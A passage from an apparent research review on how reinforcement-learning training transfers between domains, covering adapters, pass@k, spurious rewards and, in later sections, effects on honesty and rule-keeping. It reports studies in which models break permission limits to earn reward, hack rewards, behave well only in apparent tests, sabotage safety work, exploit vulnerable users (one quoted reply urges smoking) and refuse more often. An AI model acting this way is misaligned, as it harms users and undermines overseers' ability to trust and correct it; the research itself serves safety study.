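Model size can't be the whole reason for the disagreement, because Yao and colleagues found positive transfer in a model of about the same size. A more likely reason is that their tasks all used a command line, while a shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle have little in common. Surge AI's office tasks were varied and shared some tools with software work. Writing patches and writing exploits have even more in common, so the negative results for games and shopping offer little reassurance that training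 on one won't improve the other.

### Could an adapter confine a skill?

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. In the common low-rank form, it adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

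Since an adapter is separate from the model's original weights, a developer could attach one trained for patching only when the model is repairing software. Without it, the model would be exactly as capable as before. This would limit who benefits from the training, but not necessarily what the model can do while the adapter is attached. Both Surge AI experiments trained only a rank-32 adapter, and the one trained on office work still improved the model's software engineering, so an adapter's small size evidently doesn't keep a skill narrow.

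*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained a separate adapter for each ability an agent lacked. The system has a language model compare successful and failed attempts to find abilities that are missing much more often in the failures. In one customer-service case, a user asked the agent to cancel two reservations and change a third, but the agent cancelled the first and said goodbye. The system builds an artificial environment for each missing ability and trains an adapter in it. It then trains a router to choose one adapter for each token.

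Four adapters raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, from 32.9% to 48.2%, while a single adapter trained on all four environments raised it to 40.9%. Three adapters for software work raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 41%. Training abilities separately can therefore be more effective, whether or not it keeps them confined.

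The only evidence on whether the improvement was confined to customer service comes from testing the customer-service adapters on ToolSandBox, another test of tool use. Some of the improvement carried over. The average score rose from 0.411 to 0.482, about half the gain from training on ToolSandBox itself, but the number of perfect results rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129. Some carryover is expected, since abilities such as completing every part of a request are useful in almost any task.

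Kang and colleagues did not measure general capability or hazardous capability. The obvious experiment for a patching adapter would be to test exploit writing and a broad set of other skills with the adapter attached and detached. TRACE's router would also need a change before anyone could use it for confinement, because it always selects one of the adapters and cannot route a task to the original model alone.

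## Why gains carry over

Training on office work can improve a model's software engineering, and training on conversation can improve its mathematics. There are at least four possible reasons. Training may make abilities the model already has more reliable, or change the model so little that its other skills survive. It may build skills that combine with others, or it may only teach the model to answer in the format a test requires. Several of these can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about how much general capability the next training environment will add.

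### More reliable or more able?

Elicitation means making an ability that a model already has more reliable, and acquisition means giving it one that it lacked. A single-attempt score can't distinguish them, since a rise from 30% to 60% could come from either. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They draw n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

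pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

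Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on similar new problems and on MATH500:

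| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell by about 5 points. Most of that fall came late in training. After 150 steps, the trained model's pass@256 on MATH500 was still slightly higher than the starting model's, so a short run doesn't necessarily narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

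With many attempts, a model may also guess the right answer, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the starting model rarely solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. Guessing is much harder in programming, where the trained model solved 20 of about 50 sampled problems and the starting model solved 19 of those 20.

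*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems at the edge of a model's ability, where training can commit the model to an approach that excludes rare correct solutions. This is plausible under GRPO. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct solution and so provide no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the weights, with no signal from those failed groups to preserve the rare solution.

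### Rewards that carry no information

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might sometimes work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. One such habit in this model was reasoning through problems in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

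Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

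*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems came from sources that don't appear in Qwen's listed training data. But training on new problems could still make a model better at recalling a test it has memorised.

In a newer experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using arithmetic questions generated for the purpose. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. After 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. OLMo 2's developers then switched to a more selective mixture of text, and 5 billion tokens later random rewards alone added an average of 26.8 points.

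Memorised answers can't fully explain gains on newly generated questions, but the effect of random rewards is erratic. Four of the eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points ended between 59% and 77.5%, and at other points in this later stage random rewards lowered accuracy by as much as 11.8 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real questions still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. At least in some runs, then, the model got better at arithmetic without practising any, which is hard to describe as acquiring a new skill. Mao and colleagues allow that it may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

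### Problems the starting model couldn't solve

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can also add abilities. Cheng and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison with models trained on their full six-domain collection. On AIME, their 7-billion-weight model lost its lead over its starting model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but their 32-billion-weight model kept its lead throughout. On Zebra puzzles, logic grids in which the solver works out who lives in which house, both models solved puzzles that their starting models failed to solve in the same number of attempts.

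The collection includes Zebra puzzles, so this is evidence that a model can acquire skills it practises, but not that it acquires others. Cheng and colleagues also found that more random sampling improved pass@k at large k, so the measure depends partly on settings unrelated to training.

Yin and colleagues tested transfer directly on 90 AIME problems from three years. Their trained models beat the raw Qwen3-4B model at every number of attempts up to 32. With 32 attempts, the raw model solved 30 problems, the mathematics-trained model 35 and the chat-trained model 33. But on the 2026 exam, the only one held after the raw model's release, the raw model solved 11 of 30 problems, the mathematics-trained model 9 and the chat-trained model 8. These differences are too small to be conclusive, and 32 attempts may be too few for a starting model to catch up with its trained versions.

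Agents may be the best case for the view that training adds new abilities, because a tool can supply information that repeated guessing would not. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions that required two searches in sequence, the original model solved 77 of 100 within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The training did not include mathematics, and the number of mathematics problems the model could solve in repeated attempts stayed at 84 of 100.

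Zhai and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do. A split as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about one time in five. The original model may also have been able to solve the five new questions, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.5% after training.

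*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the name of the training method matters less than whether the training changes which behaviours the model can reach. A reward alone makes existing behaviours more or less common, but combined with search, interaction or new information, it can help create new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case that ordering tasks in a curriculum helps the model do things it couldn't do before.

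### How far training moves a model

Elicitation explains why skills improve, but training must also preserve the skills it doesn't target. Reinforcement learning may do this better than imitation because the model learns from its own attempts. Each update changes the probability of text the model might have written anyway, while imitation pushes it towards text from another source.

Researchers measure the size of the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token:

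KL = sum over tokens of p(new) × ln(p(new) ÷ p(old))

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model is equally likely to continue with "So" or "But". If training changes the split to 60–40, the divergence is about 0.02. It is about 0.08 for 70–30 and 0.37 for 90–10.

Huan and colleagues compared their mathematics-trained models with the original Qwen3-14B-Base:

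| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence on following instructions | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average change in a token's rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The last row shows how far each trained model's chosen tokens had moved in the original model's ranking of likely tokens. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email. Only 14 tokens changed rank in the reinforcement-learning model's response, compared with 158 in the response of the model that had imitated long reasoning, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The habit of reasoning at length had spread to a task that didn't need it, though a longer response also contains more tokens that can change.

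Huan and colleagues also measured changes in the models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They reduced these to two dimensions and calculated how far their average position had moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, it moved 36.9 units in the reinforcement-learning model, 38.2 in the model that imitated long reasoning and 113.7 in the one that imitated short solutions. Of the first two models, only the one that imitated long reasoning became much worse at these tasks, so the distance is a poor guide to how much skill a model loses. The imitation runs also used a much higher learning rate, which may explain some of the difference in all these measures.

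Zhai and colleagues compared two copies of their search agent without relying on internal measurements. They trained one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation, using the same 200 questions. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches. The copy trained by reinforcement learning tried 46, and the imitation copy only 15. The imitation copy also failed on seven two-search questions that the original could solve, and solved only three that the original could not.

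Imitation can widen the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, and found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions beat its starting model at every k they tested. R1 was a much stronger reasoner than its student, so its solutions contained approaches the student could learn. Yue and colleagues also found that penalizing a model for drifting from the original during reinforcement learning left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so staying close to the original doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its range.

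A small disturbance can explain why a model trained on mathematics still follows instructions, but not why the same model gained 10.9 points in programming.

### Skills that combine

Training may also strengthen skills that many tasks share. A model that has separately learned to find a film's director and to find a person's nationality might combine the two to answer a question about the nationality of a film's director. This is called composition, and it would let training on some tasks produce the ability to do others.

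Zhai and colleagues' two-search questions have this form, but the agent practised the complete task, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could combine skills it had learned separately. The researchers think the agent mainly learned to make better use of what it found, for two reasons. Both the original and the trained agent gained little from more than two rounds of searching, and the original model was better at predicting the trained model's searches than its reasoning about the results. But when they gave one model's search results to the other, the differences were within the margin of error.

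A direct test would be to train a model on two operations separately, then check whether it can apply one to the result of the other in cases where the starting model fails even after many attempts.

Composition also makes elicitation hard to distinguish from acquisition. Suppose a task has 30 independent steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 800 attempts. If training raises the per-step rate to 98%, the model completes the task 55% of the time. It has learned no new step, but for practical purposes it has gained a new ability. The agents in the earlier experiments that learned to test their work and meet every requirement may have improved partly in this way.

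### Format and length

Learning the expected answer format accounted for some of the apparent transfer in the earlier experiments, and Yin and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. One model scored 58.5% on HumanEval before training on mathematics problems, 7.3% after one pass through them, and 81.1% after five. The model can't have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores to how quickly each run learned the response format.

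Format explains less of the improvement in mathematics, which Yin and colleagues attributed mostly to fewer reasoning errors after counting errors by type. Longer answers aren't a general explanation either. The median MATH500 response was 466 tokens before training and between 433 and 557 afterwards. When Cheng and colleagues trained on single domains, responses grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and table questions. In conversation, a bigger change was that the models learned to end their responses. On one test, 25.6% of the raw model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training.

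Pass@k only partly guards against these artefacts. A model that rarely uses the right format will sometimes use it by chance, so it will catch up with a trained model after many attempts. Eliciting a reasoning skill would produce the same pattern.

A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that before anyone credits training with better reasoning, it should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

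### Does spillover run out?

If most transfer is elicitation, each environment draws on the same stock of abilities that the model has but doesn't use reliably. Spillover should then shrink as training continues. Yin and colleagues' experiments with two rounds of training allow a small check, because they gave the same chat training to a raw model and to models that had already practised with checked answers:

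| Model before chat training | Change on MATH500 | Change on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | +7.6 | +23.8 |
| Already trained on mathematics | +3.4 | +1.9 |
| Already trained on many subjects | +2.4 | −1.9 |

Spillover to mathematics fell by more than half, and spillover to programming became too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the decline must be due to format, which a model only has to learn once.

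Yue and colleagues' longer run supports the same conclusion. The first 150 steps added 14.9 points on new problems, and the next 300 added only 3.2, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The model's single-attempt accuracy was still about 40 points below what the starting model could reach with 256 attempts, so training on one set of problems apparently stopped bringing out general ability long before that ability was exhausted. A different environment might have brought out more.

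These models are small, so any conclusion about frontier models is an inference. If training mostly elicits abilities a model already has, adding a safety environment to a heavily trained model would produce a small ΔG, even with extra compute. The safety gain could also shrink, because ordinary coding practice may already have brought out most of the model's ability to patch software.

Spillover can continue if environments teach new skills or working habits. Kimi K2.7 Code was already a specialised coding model when Mehta and colleagues trained it, and it still gained an average of 7 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. A new pretrained model may also give later training more latent abilities to bring out. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a brief change in the training text greatly increased what later training could bring out. A developer that measures little spillover in one generation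 of models should therefore measure it again in the next.

Even pure elicitation can be dangerous. An attacker can automatically check whether an exploit works, and so can tolerate many failures, but raising the success rate from 1% to 50% still cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 2.

A developer could test which explanation holds by adding the same safety environment to copies of a model saved early, midway and late in its reinforcement learning, and giving matching copies an equal amount of ordinary training. The developer would repeat each run several times, then compare pass@1 and pass@k on new tests from other domains whose answers are hard to guess. If the environment only elicits skills the model already has, spillover should shrink from the early copy to the late one, and the starting copy should catch up when given enough attempts. If the late copy still improves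 on unrelated tasks and solves problems that its starting copy fails thousands of times, the environment is teaching it something new.

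## How training in one domain changes honesty and rule-keeping elsewhere

Training in one domain can change a model's conduct in others. A model that practises office tasks may start to ignore limits on its permissions, and one that practises careful medical advice may become more honest about its programming. Researchers measure these changes by counting, for example, the lies a model tells, the rules it breaks and the harmful requests it carries out. In some experiments, they test whether training a model to be more capable makes its conduct worse. In others, they reward good conduct in a few kinds of situation and check whether conduct improves elsewhere.

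### Doing more work by breaking the rules

A model that hacks its reward often avoids the work it was supposed to do, but it can also break rules to do more work if the reward depends only on output. Shen (2026) built tasks of this kind in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In one, an agent completes computing jobs using its own resources and requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests, but the software lets it exceed the limit and finish more jobs.

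In every task, the agent can reach the goal within the rules, but at least one way of breaking them scores higher than any permitted strategy. Shen checks both conditions by running example solutions. A violation counts as profitable only if the attempt scores higher than the best permitted strategy could.

Shen trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using GRPO. One copy received only the task reward. Another received the same reward minus 1 point for any attempt that broke a rule. On the task with limited requests, each copy made 48 attempts under the limit and 48 with wider permission:

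| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, under the limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished with no violation, under the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The task reward made the model better at the job, since it also did more work when it was allowed to use the extra requests. But it exceeded the limit in most attempts when it was not. A developer that measured only the amount and quality of the work would see an improvement in both settings.

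The penalty works if it costs more than the violation earns. If V(rules broken) is the highest reward available by breaking the rules and V(rules kept) the highest available within them, keeping the rules is the better strategy when

penalty > V(rules broken) − V(rules kept)

In one pair of attempts, the model trained with the penalty made 9 outside requests under the limit and completed 70.8% of the work. With wider permission, it made 17 and completed all of it. Exceeding the limit would have added about 0.29 to its reward, much less than the penalty of 1. The method depends on a program that can detect every violation, which is easy when the rule limits the number of requests but much harder when it forbids lying.

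A model can learn to break rules even when only a few of its training tasks reward violations. Shen trained one copy of a model on a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, and another copy only on tasks that did. After equal amounts of training, the rate of profitable violations was 18.8% for the first copy and 81.3% for the second. But when Shen continued training on the mixture, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates. A developer that tested the model only at the earlier stage could have concluded that the mixture was fairly safe. Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules only partly fixed the problem.

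### How far cheating spreads

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) examines four other loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to claim too often that their answers were correct, to copy text that an automatic measure rewarded, and to change a score that the environment left exposed. Normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved at the same time. The habits carried over to other tasks in limited ways, and they also passed to models that imitated the cheating model's answers. In several cases, they lasted longer in models that learned them through reinforcement learning than in the imitators.

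Shen also found that cheating sometimes spread to outside tests. In one, a model trained only on resource limits had to build a program that makes numerical predictions. It left the forbidden test answers among the program's inputs, which the original model had not done. The program's error was almost zero, but its predictions failed once the answers were hidden. On 25 tasks from another outside test, a copy trained on software validation triggered a cheating alarm in 68% of attempts, compared with 32% for the original. Shen chose these tasks as illustrations, so they show that cheating can spread but not how often it does.

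Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model in one narrow form of misbehaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this after training models to write insecure code. Later that year, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* linked the effect to reward hacking. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, models that were taught about reward hacks and then trained in environments that allowed them reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including by attempting to sabotage safety work.

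The timing suggests that learning to hack caused the wider misconduct. Because the models already knew about the hacks, the experiment is better evidence of what happens when a model learns to cheat than of how often ordinary training teaches cheating. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, note that Anthropic found several remedies, including more varied safety training, but published few of the details needed to replicate the work. A later project, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found that a model trained to hack rewards made unauthorised attacks on computer systems in simulations, which it never did before that training.

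One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training strengthens some of them. A model rewarded for cheating may then adopt the character of a cheater, including that character's other habits. Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside a model that correspond to harmful characters, and strengthening those patterns increased misconduct across many tasks. If this explanation is right, rewarding good conduct should spread too. But it doesn't yet explain why exploiting loopholes carried over only in limited ways in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*.

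### When larger models exploit people more

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether the same training has the same effect on different models. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in three settings. Another language model played the users and scored the responses by how satisfied each user would be. Half the users were "gameable": they preferred responses that pleased them now even if the advice would harm them later. One was an aspiring fashion model who asked about taking up smoking to stay thin. A trained chatbot replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try".

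Eshuijs and colleagues scored how far each model exploited its users, by encouraging harmful behaviour or echoing their political views, and subtracted the score for ordinary users from the score for gameable ones. They then calculated rank correlations between the largest gap during training and two properties of the models:

| Setting | Correlation with size | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
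| Therapy chatbot, user has an ongoing problem | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| General chatbot, user considers a harmful action for the first time | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| General chatbot, political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less when acting as therapists but more when acting as general chatbots. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the general advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. When they also told it which users were vulnerable and made all users write in the same style, larger models tended to exploit users less, as in the therapy setting. Larger models therefore seem to be better both at following an explicit reason for caution and at detecting from a user's tone that they want approval.

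The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of safety training. In the therapy setting, Eshuijs and colleagues compared two chat models with the raw pretrained models behind them. The raw models learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did, but the chat versions of those raw models learned to do so very little. They credit safety training for the difference, though the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions. Their explanation fits how GRPO works, since the reward has few harmful responses to strengthen if a model almost never encourages smoking.

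Testing a model before training would not have revealed the risk. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights all began the therapy setting with a gap of zero, but after training the 4-billion-weight model exploited users more than the two smallest models did. Most of the safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would exploit users. A sycophancy test did predict this for general advice, where resisting sycophancy had a correlation of −0.87 with exploiting users. But capability was a slightly better predictor, and Ren and colleagues had already found that more capable models were more sycophantic, so the test may have added little information beyond capability.

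### Does ordinary training wear safety away?

Most mathematics and programming tasks don't deliberately reward misconduct, but training on them could still weaken safe behaviour because the model isn't practising it. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by preparing models before the usual later stages of training. They trained raw Qwen3 models on about 200 million tokens of documents and reasoning that the models had written themselves. This text covered the same points for harmful and ordinary requests: what the user wants, which facts matter, and what could happen if the model answers.

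They then applied GRPO to prepared and unprepared models with 4 billion parameters, using either 5,000 prompts, half of them about safety, or 5,000 general prompts with no safety reward. The unprepared model's final safety score was 13.2 points lower with the general prompts than with the mixed ones. For the prepared model, the difference was only 1.4 points. General ability hardly differed between the two kinds of training.

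It would be easy to read the 13.2 points as damage done by general training. But the comparison is between two ways of spending the same training, so part or all of the difference may be an improvement that the unprepared model missed. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning results allow a comparison with the starting point. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts that succeeded, before and after each model imitated its own worked answers to general questions:

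| Model | Unprepared, before | Unprepared, after | Prepared, before | Prepared, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 26.3% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 11.6% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The unprepared models became safer although they had seen no safety examples. The format of the worked answers included a question about consequences, which may have helped. The prepared models, which started out safer, became slightly less safe. When the unprepared models imitated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the smallest became less safe, with a rate of 37.3%, and the other two became somewhat safer.

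An agent that operates a computer became worse at avoiding attacks by a similarly small amount. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate three kinds of behaviour: completing ordinary tasks, working around hazards such as fake websites, and refusing harmful requests. They then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. The model's success rate on those tasks rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks it avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

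OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. Researchers gave it reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. During this stage, its scores improved on every test of conduct in conversation except one about blackmail.

The experiment mainly tested whether stories about AI systems affect a model's own behavior. Before the reasoning training, one copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose well, another on the same number in which they chose badly, and a third on neither set. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the two copies trained on these documents usually behaved about equally well, and on one test the copy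 trained on the bad examples did better. The three copies' average scores on agent tasks were not significantly different.

Anthropic found that training a model on documents based on a written specification of good behaviour, then on examples of good conduct, reduced misconduct more than training on the examples alone, whether it used 1,250 examples or 80,000. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining the reasons for good conduct improved behaviour in new situations more than demonstrations alone did, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

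These results are compatible with Shen's. Shen's model could score higher by breaking a rule, which is usually not possible on a mathematics problem with a sound answer check. The size of the effect on conduct therefore probably depends more on whether an environment's scoring rewards misconduct than on whether the environment is meant to train capability. A safety environment with a faulty grader could do more harm than an ordinary mathematics environment.

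### OpenAI's test of beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in many others, which would be the positive counterpart of emergent misalignment. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, from medicine and law to creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. A conversation about truthfulness might require the model being tested to correct an unsupported medical claim, while one about caution might ask it to plan a risky update to a machine's software in stages.

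Researchers trained two models from the same starting model with the same amount of compute. They trained one on a mixture of 5% trait conversations and 95% standard reinforcement-learning data, and the baseline only on standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

The more important comparison used 53 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues had not designed for the training, covering deception, reward hacking, scheming, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and the average improvement overall was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. The model did not improve on the other nine evaluations and did significantly worse on three of them. The paper does not name the nine, so readers can't tell whether they have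 something in common.

To test transfer between domains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with health conversations as the only trait data, again 5% of the total. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Four of the tests outside health were:

| Test (higher is better) | Baseline | Health conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cheat on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
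| Doesn't deceive in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Gives acceptable answers about its goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

All but the last difference are statistically significant. Transfer also worked in the other direction: a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations. The transfer from health training alone initially surprised Jagadeesh and colleagues, and it is the best evidence so far that honesty trained on one kind of task can transfer to another.

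The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative evaluations, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten. This control run performed about as well as the baseline, which makes it less likely that the baseline was just an unlucky training run.

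### Refusals, tests and pressure

A model can appear more honest by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the conduct evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In a test about users who become emotionally dependent on the model, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. They also rose in ordinary conversation, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits it was trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.061, and the change was close to zero for scheming (+0.002) and deception in written reasoning (−0.003). Refusing may be the right response to many of these scenarios, so the original gains could still be real improvements, but they are weaker evidence that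 the model becomes more honest when it doesn't refuse.

Refusals can't explain the improvement on impossible coding tasks, because the trait-trained model refused fewer of them. With refusals excluded, the score still rose from 0.145 to 0.364. However, a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks found nearly equal misconduct rates in the two models, 49.7% and 47.3%. How much cheating trait training prevents evidently depends on which tasks researchers choose or how they count cheating.

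The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real users, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of these. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a situation looks artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that recognising tests could have contributed to the gains.

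The trained behavior was fairly resistant to prompts that pushed against it. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not become generally unresponsive to instructions.

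Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. In a model that had received no reinforcement learning, the score for general misalignment fell by 0.36, a clear case of emergent misalignment. In the trait-trained model, it fell by only 0.08. This comparison doesn't show that the trait training was responsible for the difference, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

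### Why safe behaviour may transfer less well than ability

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. They start with a simple system that an agent steers one step at a time:

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

A, B and D are fixed matrices. A fourth matrix, Q, defines the task by setting the penalty for each departure from the desired state. Each Q has a best rule, K(Q), for choosing an action from the current state. This rule maximizes average reward if the agent ignores safety, but if the agent has to be safe, it maximizes reward under the worst disturbances within a limit on their total size.

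Slutzky and colleagues then ask how much the best rule can change when the task changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant measures this:

Lip(K) = largest possible value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ ÷ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The double bars denote the size of the difference between two matrices. With a constant of 2, tasks that differ by 0.1 have best rules that differ by at most 0.2. With a constant of 50, the rules can differ by as much as 5, so knowing the best rule for one task helps much less in finding the best rule for the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the constant for safe rules can be arbitrarily larger than the constant for unsafe ones, even if the agent has learned the training tasks perfectly.

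They found the same pattern in experiments with more realistic agents. In one, a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to different destinations while avoiding dangerous areas or coping with disturbances. In another, a Llama 3.2 model handled customer records while avoiding situations marked as risky and responding when something went wrong. Each agent learned by imitating either a teacher that took these precautions or one that ignored them. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents copied the safe teacher much less accurately.

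The argument relies on a Lipschitz constant, which describes the worst case, but typical tasks may be easier. The experiments also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and they measured how far an agent's actions were from its teacher's, not how much harm those actions would cause.

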